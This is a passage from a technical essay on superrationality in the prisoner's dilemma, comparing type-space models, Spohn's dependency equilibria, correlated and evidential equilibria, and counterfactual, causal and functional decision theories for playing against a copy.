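The restriction to finite sets does not affect superrationality, because a superrational player considers only one situation possible. The superrational type exists even without a universal space, since one can write it down in a space of its own. The universal space ensures that the player is not superrational merely because the model contains no other beliefs she could hold.

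### Matching types from different spaces

If A and B draw their types from separate sets, they cannot have the same type. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore define an identification relation, which pairs types that have corresponding beliefs. With two players, a type of A may match a type of B only if each situation that A considers possible corresponds to one that B considers possible, with the same expected action and matching expected types. With more players, one may also reorder the players before comparing their beliefs.

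One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which player A's possible types are r, s and t, and player B's are u and w. Each type considers only one situation possible.

| Player | Type | The only situation considered possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | r | B cooperates and is of type u |
| A | s | B defects and is of type w |
| A | t | B defects and is of type u |
| B | u | A cooperates and is of type r |
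| B | w | A defects and is of type s |

Types r and u match, because each expects cooperation from a player of the other type. Types s and w match in the same way, except that they expect defection. Type t matches neither of B's types. It can't match u, because t expects defection and u expects cooperation. It can't match w either, because t expects defection from a player of type u, while w expects it from one of type s, and u and s do not match.

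If A is of type r and cooperates, she is in the superrational state (C, r). The corresponding state for B is (C, u), so both players cooperate in these states. But Tohmé and Viglizzo also list (D, s) and (D, w) as superrational states, then remark that the action in them is not superrationally justifiable. This disqualifies both states under their own definition, which requires the action in a superrational state to be justifiable. If (D, s) and (D, w) did count, they would also refute the theorem, since both players would be in superrational states and defect, even though cooperating would be the only justifiable action.

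The mistake is easy to correct, but it shows that matching types contributes little. Types s and w resemble each other as closely as r and u do. A player of type s who defects expects defection from someone whose beliefs mirror hers, and she is right if B is of type w and defects too.

### Why the belief alone does not justify cooperating

Suppose A is of type r and wants only to earn as much as possible. She is certain that B will cooperate, so she expects 3 if she cooperates and 5 if she defects. She has every belief that the definition of a superrational type requires, yet she does better by defecting. If B is of type u and reasons the same way, both defect and both get 1. Tohmé and Viglizzo acknowledge that a player of superrational type may still choose some other action, so they add the rule that she plays what she expects the others to play.

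Believing that B will cooperate makes defecting more attractive to A. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability q, she expects 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) from defecting, so she gains 1 + q by defecting. This gain rises from 1 if she is certain that he will defect to 2 if she is certain that he will cooperate. By Aumann and Brandenburger's definition, A is therefore irrational if she cooperates, whatever she believes about B's action.

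The same thing happens in the Platonia dilemma. A player who is sure that each of the other nineteen will send with probability 1/20 has about a 38 percent chance of winning if she sends for certain, and just under 2 percent if she rolls the die.

In some games, though, the belief is enough without a special rule. In Bob Wolf's button game, a player who is certain that nobody else will push gets $1,000 by holding back and $100 by pushing, so everyone holding back is also a Nash equilibrium. But the game was hard because players could doubt one another, and superrational types have no such doubt. Tohmé and Viglizzo's rule applies only to these types, so it doesn't cover a player who is 99 percent sure that the others are of her own type. A type space can represent reverberant doubt in full detail, but their account has no rule for a player who has it.

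In the prisoner's dilemma, A needs to know what B will do if she defects. Her type does not specify this, because f(t) is a single set of beliefs about B, not one set for each action she might take. One player of type r might think that B would defect if she did, and another might think that B would cooperate regardless. Hofstadter and Scott Buresh disagreed about this, but a type space would assign both players the same type.

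This gap comes from using Harsanyi's model for a purpose he did not design it for. In his model, each player assigns probabilities at least to the unknown variables that do not depend on the players' own choices of strategy. For example, a rival's costs stay the same whatever price a player charges, so she needs only one set of beliefs about them. Tohmé and Viglizzo replace uncertainty about payoffs with uncertainty about actions. Using only one set of beliefs about the other player's action treats that action as unrelated to her own choice, whereas Hofstadter argues that the two are related.

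Aumann and Brandenburger include a player's own action in her type, so two players of the same type must act alike. They remark that a player is free to act differently, but that the state of the world is then a different one. But when they test whether her action is rational, they compare it with her alternatives while holding her beliefs about the others fixed. Under that test, she would still gain by defecting.

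Tohmé and Viglizzo reply that superrationality constrains payoff maximization with the assumption that all the players identify with each other and will therefore play the same action. On their view, a player's beliefs affect which options she considers as well as how she evaluates them. They acknowledge that only a limited view of the decision problem can justify choosing superrationally in general. Someone who sees the prisoner's dilemma as a choice between both cooperating and both defecting will cooperate, without considering the payoff of 5 she could get by defecting alone.

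This is a consistent description of a superrational player, and it fits Hofstadter's instruction to compare outcomes on the diagonal. But her type does not explain why she considers only those outcomes. Hofstadter's player compares the two matching outcomes before she knows which will occur, whereas a player of superrational type starts out certain that the other player will cooperate. Given that certainty, mutual defection has probability zero, and she has no reason to compare it with anything. Her type also cannot represent the belief that the other player will do whatever she does, because her beliefs do not cover her own action.

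In *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games*, superrational players believe that they reason identically and reach identical conclusions. Sharing a superrational type guarantees only that players have identical beliefs, so Tohmé and Viglizzo add the rule for choosing to get identical conclusions. To derive that rule instead of assuming it, they would have to specify what each player believes about the others for each action she could take, or add a rule for what the others would have done if she had acted differently.

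## How can one's own choice be evidence about another player's choice?

To believe that B will do whatever she does, A needs a separate expectation about B for each of her own actions. Suppose she thinks that their choices will match with probability q, whichever action she takes. If she cooperates, B cooperates with probability q, so she expects 3q. If she defects, B defects with probability q, so she expects

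q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating is better when 3q exceeds 5 − 4q, which happens once q is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. At q = 1 she is comparing 3 with 1, as Hofstadter wanted. At q = 1/2 her choice tells her nothing about B's, and defecting wins by 3 to 1.5. With the general payoffs R, S, T and P from earlier, the threshold is

(T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

If the lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 7, for example, A needs a matching probability above 7/9.

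The chance of a match can also depend on what A does. Let x be the probability that B cooperates if A cooperates, and y the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is then worth 3x and defecting 1 + 4y. If x and y are equal, defecting is worth more, however likely B is to cooperate. A has a reason to cooperate only if B is sufficiently less likely to cooperate when she defects. For example, if x is 0.9, y has to be below 0.425.

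These calculations follow evidential decision theory, since A values each action by what she should expect on learning that she takes it. They take q as given, but some values of q are inconsistent with the choices they lead to. Suppose A puts q at 0.8 and therefore cooperates. If B has the same beliefs and reasons in the same way, he cooperates too, so the probability that they match is 1, not 0.8. A model can keep q below 1 by making A unsure whether B resembles her, or by treating their similarity as a matter of degree. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn instead looks for beliefs that both players can consistently hold while acting on them.

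### Dependency equilibrium

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, says the idea came to him 24 years earlier, but he put it aside because it seemed "of doubtful sense". He returned to it because he could not accept a theory of rationality on which cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could never be rational.

He starts with a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of the players' actions. From it one can work out what a player should expect if she takes a particular action. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for every player i, every action s that she takes with positive probability, and every alternative t,

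E(uᵢ | i plays s) ≥ E(uᵢ | i plays t).

Here E(uᵢ | i plays s) is player i's average payoff across the cases in which she plays s. If she might take either of two actions, both must therefore have the same conditional payoff. This distribution passes the test in the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| **A defects** | 1/7 | 3/7 |

A cooperates with probability 3/7, and B cooperates in two thirds of those cases, so cooperating is worth 3 × 2/3 = 2 to her. She defects with probability 4/7, and B cooperates in a quarter of those cases, so defecting is worth 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. The same calculation holds for B. Spohn treats these probabilities as beliefs about what the players will do, not as the result of deliberate randomizing.

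The prisoner's dilemma has a whole range of such equilibria. For any payoff v between 1 and 3, both actions are worth v to both players if the probabilities are

- v(v − 1)/(9 − v) for mutual cooperation,
- (3 − v)(v − 1)/(9 − v) for each of the two mismatches,
- (5 − v)(3 − v)/(9 − v) for mutual defection.

The table above shows the case v = 2. At v = 15/7, the players match with probability 5/7 whichever action either of them takes. The threshold in the simple model is also 5/7, the only matching probability at which each player is indifferent between the actions.

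### Actions that have probability zero

At v = 3 the formulas make mutual cooperation certain. Defecting then has probability zero, so calculating its conditional payoff would require dividing by zero. But A needs to know that payoff before she can rule out defecting.

Spohn solves the problem by treating the certain case as the limit of a sequence of distributions in which every outcome has a positive probability. Suppose that, for a small number ε, both players cooperate with probability 1 − 4ε, each of the two mismatched outcomes has probability ε, and both defect with probability 2ε. A defects with probability 3ε, and B cooperates in a third of those cases, so A's expected payoff from defecting is 5/3 + 2/3 = 7/3, however small ε is. Her expected payoff from cooperating is slightly less than 3 and approaches 3 as ε shrinks to zero. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff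 in the limit, which makes certain mutual cooperation a dependency equilibrium.

Shares other than a third also work. If B would cooperate with probability y in the rare case that A defects, defecting is worth 1 + 4y to A, which is at most 3 as long as y is at most 1/2. The same holds for B. Mutual cooperation with certainty is thus an equilibrium if each player would defect at least half the time in the rare case that the other defects.

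Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus show in *Dependency Equilibria* that giving the players an ordered list of probability distributions yields the same results without taking limits. The first distribution might assign probability 1 to both players cooperating. A player uses the second only if something happens to which the first assigned probability 0, such as a defection.

Mutual defection with certainty also satisfies Spohn's definition of an equilibrium. If a player's rare cooperation met cooperation with probability x, it would be worth 3x, which is no better than the 1 from mutual defection as long as x is at most 1/3. This matters for Hofstadter's argument, and for a similar one that the philosopher Lawrence Davis gave in 1977, both of which hold that people in the same situation act in the same way. Spohn agrees that they should cooperate but finds the argument "too quick", because players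 who both defect also act in the same way. Under his definition, the argument needs A to believe that B would match her even if she did something she is certain not to do. Cooperating is then worth 3 to her, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. If she believes only that they will in fact do the same thing, mutual defection can still be an equilibrium.

### Correlated equilibrium

Game theory already had a solution concept that uses a joint distribution over players' actions, correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In the usual description, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player only her own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying while the others obey.

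Spohn's and Aumann's definitions differ in what a player expects of the others when she considers disobeying. Suppose a mediator uses the table of sevenths above and tells A to cooperate. She infers a probability of 2/3 that he also told B to cooperate. If she obeys, she expects a payoff of 2. If she defects, B will still do what the mediator told him, so she expects 5 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 11/3. Defecting is worth 11/3 under Aumann's definition, which uses B's behaviour in the cases where the mediator told A to cooperate, but only 2 under Spohn's, which uses B's behaviour in the cases where A defects.

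If a mediator tells a player in the prisoner's dilemma to cooperate, she gains by defecting, whatever she infers about the other player's instructions. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium. The mediator's signals can correlate the players' actions, but a player who ignores her signal does not change what the other player does.

Signals can raise payoffs in other games, such as a version of Chicken that Spohn works through. Both players get 6 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. The Nash equilibrium in which both randomize gives each about 4.67. The best correlated equilibrium that treats them alike gives each 5.25, and the best such dependency equilibrium gives each 6, because both players are certain to yield. Neither the set of correlated equilibria nor the set of dependency equilibria contains the other,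 but on Spohn's definition both contain every Nash equilibrium.

### Evidential equilibria and magical thinking

According to the economists al-Nowaihi and Dhami (*Evidential Equilibria*, 2016), people who are unsure what others will do often treat their own actions as a sign of what like-minded players will do. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami regard this as a psychological heuristic or bias, and model it to explain experimental behaviour that standard equilibrium concepts explain poorly.

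Their model takes as given a "social projection function" for each player, which states how likely the others are to take each action for each strategy she might use. She picks the strategy that is best according to this function. The result is a consistent evidential equilibrium if each player's function correctly predicts what the others do, given the strategy she actually uses. If the functions predict the same behaviour whatever the players do, the model reduces to Nash equilibrium.

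The consistency condition rules out the player who thinks that B will match her with probability 0.8, because she and B both cooperate and her function gave B's cooperation only an 80 percent chance. But the condition applies only to the function's predictions for the strategy she uses, so she may be badly wrong about what B would do if she defected and still be in equilibrium.

Spohn and colleagues find that with two players, these equilibria are the same as dependency equilibria, apart from a technical difference over mixed strategies. With three or more players, the two kinds of equilibrium differ. In A's function, B's and C's choices are unrelated to each other once A's choice is fixed. In B's function, the same is true of A's and C's choices once B's choice is fixed. But if C tends to match A, their choices remain related even after B's choice is fixed. The players therefore can't all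 have the same view of how their choices are connected, but a dependency equilibrium requires them to.

In a 2017 paper on "magical thinking", Brendan Daley and Philipp Sadowski proposed a more critical reading. According to Spohn and colleagues, Daley and Sadowski take as given how people behave in prisoner's dilemmas, set out axioms for that behaviour, and explain it by a mistaken belief that one's own choice influences the opponent to make the same choice. The model covers the prisoner's dilemma and other symmetric two-player games.

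The accounts can agree about what A does but disagree about whether she has made a mistake. If she thinks her cooperation *causes* B's when he is in another room, she is wrong, but she may be right if she thinks only that it is a sign of his. Spohn and colleagues complain that magical thinking treats the second belief as the first. Watching people cooperate won't show which belief they hold, since both lead to the same action.

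### A common cause for the players' decisions

Spohn still has to explain how A's choice could be a sign of B's when neither affects the other. He appeals to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. The two prisoners may have worked together for years and shaped each other's way of thinking before the police separated them. Those shared habits of mind could then influence both choices.

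Causal decision theorists usually reply that when A considers defecting, she should imagine setting her action directly, independently of whatever would normally cause it. Her action then has no common cause with B's, so it can't be evidence about his.

In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn (2003) answers this question by adding the player's own decision situation to the model. An ordinary decision model represents player A's beliefs and desires but doesn't treat her having them as an event in the world. What Spohn calls a reflexive model does include this event, which causes A's action and is connected to player B's state of mind through their shared past. In *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn therefore distinguishes the independence of the players' actions, which is part of the definition of a one-shot game, from the independence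 of their decisions.

This is a good answer to the charge of magic. A can believe that their choices are correlated without believing that she controls B, and Spohn insists that his players do not believe in a causal loop. It's less clear that the correlation gives her a reason to cooperate. The gene in Nozick's example is also a common cause, but it gives the man no reason to take up baseball. Spohn can say that the cases differ because the common cause in the prisoner's dilemma works through the beliefs and desires A is acting on, so she can't treat it as settled independently of her reasoning.

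But Spohn also says that players are free to break the connection, and that they defect if they do. If A breaks it and B doesn't, A gets 5, and her shared history with B doesn't prevent this. To show that A can't get 5 this way, Spohn would have to say what B would have decided if A had broken the connection, which a probability distribution doesn't specify.

Spohn and colleagues develop the idea by imagining a social pattern that produces each player's state of mind, while the rules of rationality determine what she does in that state. A pattern is in equilibrium if no state of mind it produces has a lower conditional payoff than another the player might have had. This condition describes when a player has no complaint about her place in the pattern, but it does not advise her what to do once she is in it. Spohn and colleagues do not side with either evidential or causal decision theory,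 and hope to satisfy both.

They also prove that if the players know each other's beliefs, and know that everyone maximizes conditional expected payoff, their beliefs form a dependency equilibrium. They say this result is as trivial as the corresponding one for Nash equilibrium. It makes dependency equilibrium as well founded as Nash equilibrium if conditional expected payoff is the right thing to maximize, which causal decision theorists deny.

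### How many outcomes qualify?

Even someone who accepts Spohn's definition gets little guidance from it, because so many distributions satisfy it. Some of them are unappealing. In this one, A can expect only 1 while B expects 3:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| **A defects** | 0 | 2/5 |

If A cooperates, B cooperates a third of the time, and if she defects, he always defects. Her expected payoff is 1 either way. If B cooperates, A always cooperates, and if he defects, she cooperates half the time. His expected payoff is 3 either way. A cooperates three times in five, yet she gets no more than she could have guaranteed herself by defecting. This is the least she can get in a dependency equilibrium, because Spohn and colleagues prove that no such equilibrium gives a player less than her security level, the most she can guarantee herself whatever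 the others do.

Players can also fail to coordinate when their interests coincide completely. In the game Hi-Lo, two players get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. If each believes that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does, she expects to get nothing from either action. Any probability distribution over the two mismatched outcomes is then an equilibrium, even though both players are certain to get nothing.

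Spohn and colleagues prove that a combination of definite actions is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium. In their construction, the combination is certain to be played, and if anyone departs from it, the players adopt the beliefs of that equilibrium. A departure is then worth no more than that equilibrium, so no player expects to gain from one. Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium because mutual defection is one and cooperation is better for both players.

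The same thing happens when one person proposes a division of some money and another accepts or rejects it, and both get nothing if he rejects. Suppose the proposer can keep $3 of $4 or split it equally. The equal split is an equilibrium if the responder would reject an offer of $1 at least a third of the time, since that offer would then earn her at most $2 on average. In a version with more possible offers, every division is an equilibrium.

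In the prisoner's dilemma, rational players would cooperate under the further rule that they reject any dependency equilibrium when another is better for one of them and no worse for the other. This is because no dependency equilibrium gives either player more than 3, and only mutual cooperation with certainty gives 3 to both. Spohn and colleagues mention the rule but don't argue for it, and they leave open the general problem of choosing between equilibria. Tohmé and Viglizzo ran into the same difficulty, and had to add to their players' beliefs the requirement that the shared action be the best shared action.

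In the prisoner's dilemma, when both players might take either action, the equal-payoff conditions give two equations in the probabilities of the four outcomes, which must also add up to 1, so the solutions form a curve. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the curve has two parts. Either the two mismatches are equally likely, as in the family that runs from v = 1 to v = 3, or mutual defection is exactly twice as likely as mutual cooperation, as in the lopsided example above.

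Irem Portakal and Bernd Sturmfels began a systematic study of these equations in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022). They contrast dependency equilibria with Nash equilibria, of which a generic game (one whose payoffs follow no special pattern) has only finitely many. *Totally Mixed Conditional Independence Equilibria of Generic Games* (Bouyer, Portakal and Sendra-Arranz, 2025) proves that in a generic game, the dependency equilibria that give every outcome a positive probability either don't exist or form a smooth set whose dimension one can calculate. When each player has two actions, the set has four dimensions for three players and 1,048,555 for twenty, the number of players in Hofstadter's contest.

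Bouyer and colleagues narrow the set of dependency equilibria by drawing a graph of which players' choices may depend directly on each other. If no two players are connected, the result is Nash equilibrium, and if all are, every dependency equilibrium remains. Graphs in between give "conditional independence equilibria". In one three-player game, letting two of the players coordinate is enough to make everyone better off than in the Nash equilibrium. The method can't help with the two-person prisoner's dilemma, because there is no graph in between when there are only two players.

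### Does every Nash equilibrium belong?

Spohn wrote that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium and that this is obvious from the definitions. Later work has disputed the claim, and whether it holds depends on how one treats actions with probability zero.

Spohn requires only that an action the player never takes be no better than the ones she does take. *Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) first considers a stricter version, in which every action, taken or not, must have the same conditional payoff in the limit. This rules out some obvious Nash equilibria. For example, suppose the couple choosing between boxing and ballet both go to the boxing, which is worth 2 to A. The strict version requires ballet to be worth 2 to her as well, but it can be worth at most 1. This example suggests that the two versions differ even in generic games, contrary to what Portakal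 and Windisch say, because small changes to the payoffs would not close the gap.

They then relax the definition by letting the distributions in the sequence contain negative or even complex numbers, as long as the limit is an ordinary probability distribution. This makes the equations easier to satisfy, so every Nash equilibrium of a generic game now qualifies, but so does every combination of definite actions, including the one in which A cooperates and B defects. A gets 0 there, so defecting must also be worth 0 to her, which requires B to cooperate with a "probability" of −1/4 if she defects. Spohn's definition excludes this outcome because A could guarantee herself 1 by defecting.

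Some Nash equilibria fail even the relaxed version. Suppose one of A's actions gives her a payoff of 1 and the other a payoff of 2, whatever B does. She takes the second, and no numbers assigned to B's behaviour can make the two payoffs equal.

*Elliptic Curves in Game Theory* (Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal, 2025) proves that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium on Spohn's own definition in games with two players and two actions each. A shorter argument covers finite games of any size. Suppose each player departs from her equilibrium strategy with a small probability, independently of the others, and then chooses at random among all her actions. Every outcome then has a positive probability, and a player's action gives her no evidence about anyone else's. As the departures become rarer, the expected payoff conditional on each action approaches what that action would earn against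 the others' equilibrium strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, no action earns more than the ones she uses, so the equilibrium satisfies Spohn's definition.

Kidambi and colleagues also prove that infinitely many dependency equilibria improve on mutual defection in any prisoner's dilemma, and they conclude that mutual cooperation is itself an equilibrium. The sequence they give for this last step is faulty. In it, the second player rarely defects, but when he does, the first player nearly always cooperates. On the usual payoffs, defecting is therefore worth 5 to the second player in the limit, not 1 as they state. The conclusion still holds because the sequence given earlier, in which either player rarely defects but is met with defection two thirds of the time when he does, supports cooperation for both.

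## What does counterfactual decision theory say about playing against a twin?

Counterfactual decision theory is the view that you should judge an act by what would likely happen if you performed it. On this view, A needs to know what B would have done if A had defected, which Spohn's probability distributions don't specify. The theory's advice for playing against someone who thinks exactly as you do depends on what else would have been different if you had chosen differently.

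### Closest possible worlds

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of counterfactuals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Fourny explains that Lewis pictured the other worlds arranged around the actual one, with the most similar worlds closest. "If X were the case, Y would be the case" is true if Y holds in the closest world in which X holds.

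For example, suppose someone says, "If I had switched on the kettle, the water would have boiled." In the closest world where she switches it on, the kettle is plugged in and works, as it does in ours, so the statement is true. Worlds where she switches it on during a power cut differ from ours more than necessary.

The closest world may be one the player knows she is not in. If A is certain that she will cooperate, she has ruled out every world in which she defects, but she can still ask what would happen in the closest one. Conditional probabilities cover only the worlds she has not ruled out, so Spohn needed a special method for actions with probability zero.

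Lewis also had a rule for suppositions that could not be true. If X holds in no possible world that counts as within reach, then "if X were the case, Y would be the case" is true whatever Y is. This rule creates a problem discussed below.

### Using counterfactuals to calculate expected payoffs

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper built on Stalnaker's work to define expected utility with counterfactuals. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, compares their formula with the one for evidential decision theory (EDT). Let v(o) be the value of outcome o, and let a □→ o stand for "if I did a, the outcome would be o." Under EDT, the value of an act a is

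Σ P(o | a) · v(o),

and under Gibbard and Harper's theory it is

Σ P(a □→ o) · v(o).

Both formulas add up the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability. The first uses the probability of an outcome given that you do a, and the second uses the probability that the outcome would result if you did a.

The formulas can disagree about the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A is undecided and gives each of her actions a probability of 1/2. She also thinks B will match her with probability 0.9, whichever action she takes. By the first formula, cooperating is worth 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, and defecting is worth 5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.4. Her overall probability that B cooperates is 1/2. If she believes B would do the same thing whatever she did, the second formula uses this probability for both actions, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 3.

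The second formula does not itself require A to believe that her action would make no difference to B's. If she thought that B would match her with probability 0.9 whichever action she took, the two formulas would agree.

Gibbard and Harper's formula depends on a fact about what would have happened, and sometimes there may not be one. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a $100 ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose it is indeterminate how the coin would land, so "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both untrue. Both then have probability zero, so the formula values buying the ticket at zero, the same as refusing it. Lewis's solution was to use counterfactuals about chances, such as "if you bought the ticket, there would be a 50 percent chance of heads."

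### Is this causal decision theory under another name?

Philosophers have usually treated Gibbard and Harper's formula as a version of causal decision theory (CDT). Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that it is a separate and better theory, because what an act causes can differ from what depends on it counterfactually. Hedden describes three kinds of case:

- **Overdetermination.** You want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the breaking, but the window would break anyway, so you would be wasting your effort.
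- **Constitution.** Before dinner, you can go for a walk or sit at home. You care about having a walk and about whether dessert is cake or jello, which the cook has already decided. Going for a walk does not cause you to have a walk, because it simply is having one. A theory that counts only what your act causes would therefore seem to ignore the walk's value.
- **Determinism.** Suppose that the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together determine everything you do. If you had acted differently, the laws or the past would have been different, although you can't cause either to change. This matters if, for instance, you can bet on whether the laws and the initial state entail that you make that very bet.

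Gallow replies that the founders of CDT never held the theory that Hedden rejects. Stalnaker, Gibbard, Harper, Lewis, Howard Sobel and James Joyce all stated CDT in terms of counterfactuals. Brian Skyrms preferred to avoid unanalysed counterfactuals but accepted a version that used them. Some of them occasionally wrote as if only an act's effects mattered, but they usually wrote about what a person can influence. Throwing the rock would cause the window to break, but *whether* you throw has no influence on *whether* it breaks. CDT therefore advises you not to throw, as Hedden acknowledges.

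Gallow evaluates the walk using Lewis's version of CDT, which assigns values to combinations of an act and a state. Suppose a walk with cake is worth 4, a walk with jello 2, staying in with cake 2 and staying in with jello 0. If cake and jello are equally likely, walking is worth 3 and staying in is worth 1, so the theory does count the walk's value. Gallow argues that in the deterministic case, the advice depends on which counterfactuals are true. If Hedden and Lewis accept the same counterfactuals, their theories give the same advice.

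Gallow makes a good case that much of this dispute is about names, but also draws a distinction that matters for the prisoner's dilemma. People can often hear a counterfactual in two ways. Suppose A and her copy B both cooperate. One can say, "If A had defected, B would have defected too," or "If A had defected, B would still have cooperated." The first is a backtracking counterfactual, on which earlier or causally separate facts would have been different if A had acted differently. Causal decision theorists use the second, because they hold fixed everything A's choice does not influence. Gibbard and Harper's formula works with either reading, so it does not settle what A should do.

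### Three rules for an exact copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, B is an exact copy of A. They are in separate rooms and reason in the same way from the same information, and both know this. Here is what A should do under three rules about B, where p is the probability that B cooperates if his choice is fixed.

| What would have been different if A had chosen differently | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | A's choice |
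|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's choice and its effects | 3p | 1 + 4p | Defect |
| B's choice, because each player would still have predicted the other correctly | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| B's choice, because the procedure that both players use would have had a different output | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

CDT uses the first rule, Fourny's theory the second, and functional decision theory the third.

### Holding the copy's choice fixed

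If B's choice is fixed, A does better by defecting, whatever the probability p that B cooperates. Knowing that B is her copy changes only her estimate of p. Once she realises that B will follow the same argument, she sets p to 0, and they both defect.

This rule requires A to consider a world in which she defects and her exact copy cooperates. Suppose A and B are computers running the same deterministic program on the same input, as in the main example of the essay *Can you control the past?*, and both in fact cooperate. On Lewis's view, the closest world in which A defects has the same past as ours until just before her choice, when a tiny violation of our laws of nature changes what happens inside her machine. The violation doesn't affect B's machine, so B still cooperates.

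Gallow calls people who reason this way "miracle-lovers". Other philosophers, whom Gallow calls "backtrackers", hold the laws of nature fixed and suppose that the universe began in a slightly different state. The differences are microscopic and become noticeable only when A chooses.

Backtracking of this kind does not necessarily make B match A. If a microscopic difference changes a single bit in A's machine, she may defect while B still cooperates. That world seems closer to ours than one in which both machines hold a different program. So anyone who thinks that B would have matched A needs to claim that something the two players share would have been different, not just that the past would have been different.

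In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow points out that when we hold fixed what A's choice does not influence, it seems that if A had chosen differently, no law would have been violated and the universe would have begun in the same way. If the laws are deterministic, standard theories have to deny one of these claims. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, respond to deterministic cases by separating the counterfactuals relevant to a choice from those that are not. A causal decision theorist could therefore accept that "if I had defected, B would have too" is true in some sense, but deny that A should use it when deciding.

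### If the players would still have predicted each other

Fourny calls his theory Non-Nashian Decision Theory (NNDT). It uses the same formula as Gibbard and Harper's theory, but drops the assumption that a free choice is counterfactually independent of everything it can't cause. In Newcomb's problem, if you had chosen differently, the prediction would have been different too, and still correct. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would have chosen whatever A chose, so A compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. She is still free in the sense that she could have defected, but then B's prediction would have been different.

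NNDT gives the same values that EDT gives when A is certain that B will match her. But NNDT can give defecting a value of 1 even if A is certain that she will cooperate, because it specifies what happens in the closest world where she defects.

To defend NNDT, Fourny has to explain how B's choice could depend on A's without her causing it. He follows the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy in distinguishing causal from counterfactual independence, and uses entangled quantum particles as an example. He says that if a measurement on one particle had come out differently, the measurement on the other would have too, although neither causes the other.

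Dorst has a more everyday example. Suppose today is your only chance ever to visit a zoo. If you went, it would have been true a year ago that you were a year away from visiting one, even though your visit would not have caused anything to happen then.

These examples suggest that counterfactual dependence without causation is possible, but they don't show that B's choice depends on A's in this way. The past fact in Dorst's example is partly a fact about today, whereas B's choice is a separate event in another room. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem also leaves open whether the prediction depends on the player's choice, so it is an extra assumption about the game that the prediction would still be correct in the closest world where the player chooses differently. On Lewis's view, that world has the same past as ours, including the same prediction.

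Dorst tries to derive the match from the predictor's reliability. He argues that if you are confident a predictor will get your choice right, you should also think it does so in nearby worlds. The closest world in which you choose differently is one of these, so the prediction would have been correct there too. Applied to the twins, this argument would lead A to cooperate. Dorst admits that he has little more than intuition to support the claim about nearby worlds.

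Another problem with the argument is that what holds in nearby worlds generally may not hold in the closest world where A chooses differently. Two good clocks, for example, show the same time in nearly every nearby world, but if someone had pushed the hands of one forward, the other would not have changed. Similarly, whether B would have matched A depends on how A's different choice would have come about.

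### If the shared procedure had a different output

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) hold that you should choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever it runs. They call this functional decision theory (FDT). They compare the twins to two calculators adding 6288 and 1048. If both work properly, both show 7336, even if they differ in design and are on opposite sides of the world. When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that both outputs *subjunctively depend* on it.

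They write CDT and FDT in similar ways. Under CDT, a player chooses the action a with the highest value of

E(V | do(act = a)),

and under FDT, she chooses the one with the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

V is A's payoff, P is her set of probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a chosen value and updates only the things that depend on it. Under CDT, A changes only her own act, and B's choice does not depend on that. Under FDT, A changes the function's output, and both players' acts depend on that. If the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets 3, and if it is "defect", both defect and she gets 1.

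Cooperating can still be better for A when the copy is imperfect. If B runs the same procedure but makes a mistake 1 percent of the time, cooperating is worth 2.97 to A and defecting is worth 1.04. EDT gives the same values.

FDT differs from EDT when the players' choices are correlated for a reason other than a shared way of deciding. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the one in Paris had been green, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink. Similarly, suppose that A and B reason differently but that the same upbringing inclines both towards cooperating. A's choice may then be evidence about B's, but under FDT she should hold his fixed and defect. Spohn's appeal to a common cause is therefore enough for FDT only if the common cause gives the players the same way of deciding.

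*Cheating Death in Damascus* defends this view in terms of control. You control your algorithm's output, and your twin runs the same algorithm, so you control your twin's output too. *Can you control the past?* also accepts that you can control things you don't cause, and calls this extremely weird. A causal decision theorist can reply that "the output of the algorithm" describes two separate events, and that A controls only the one on her own machine.

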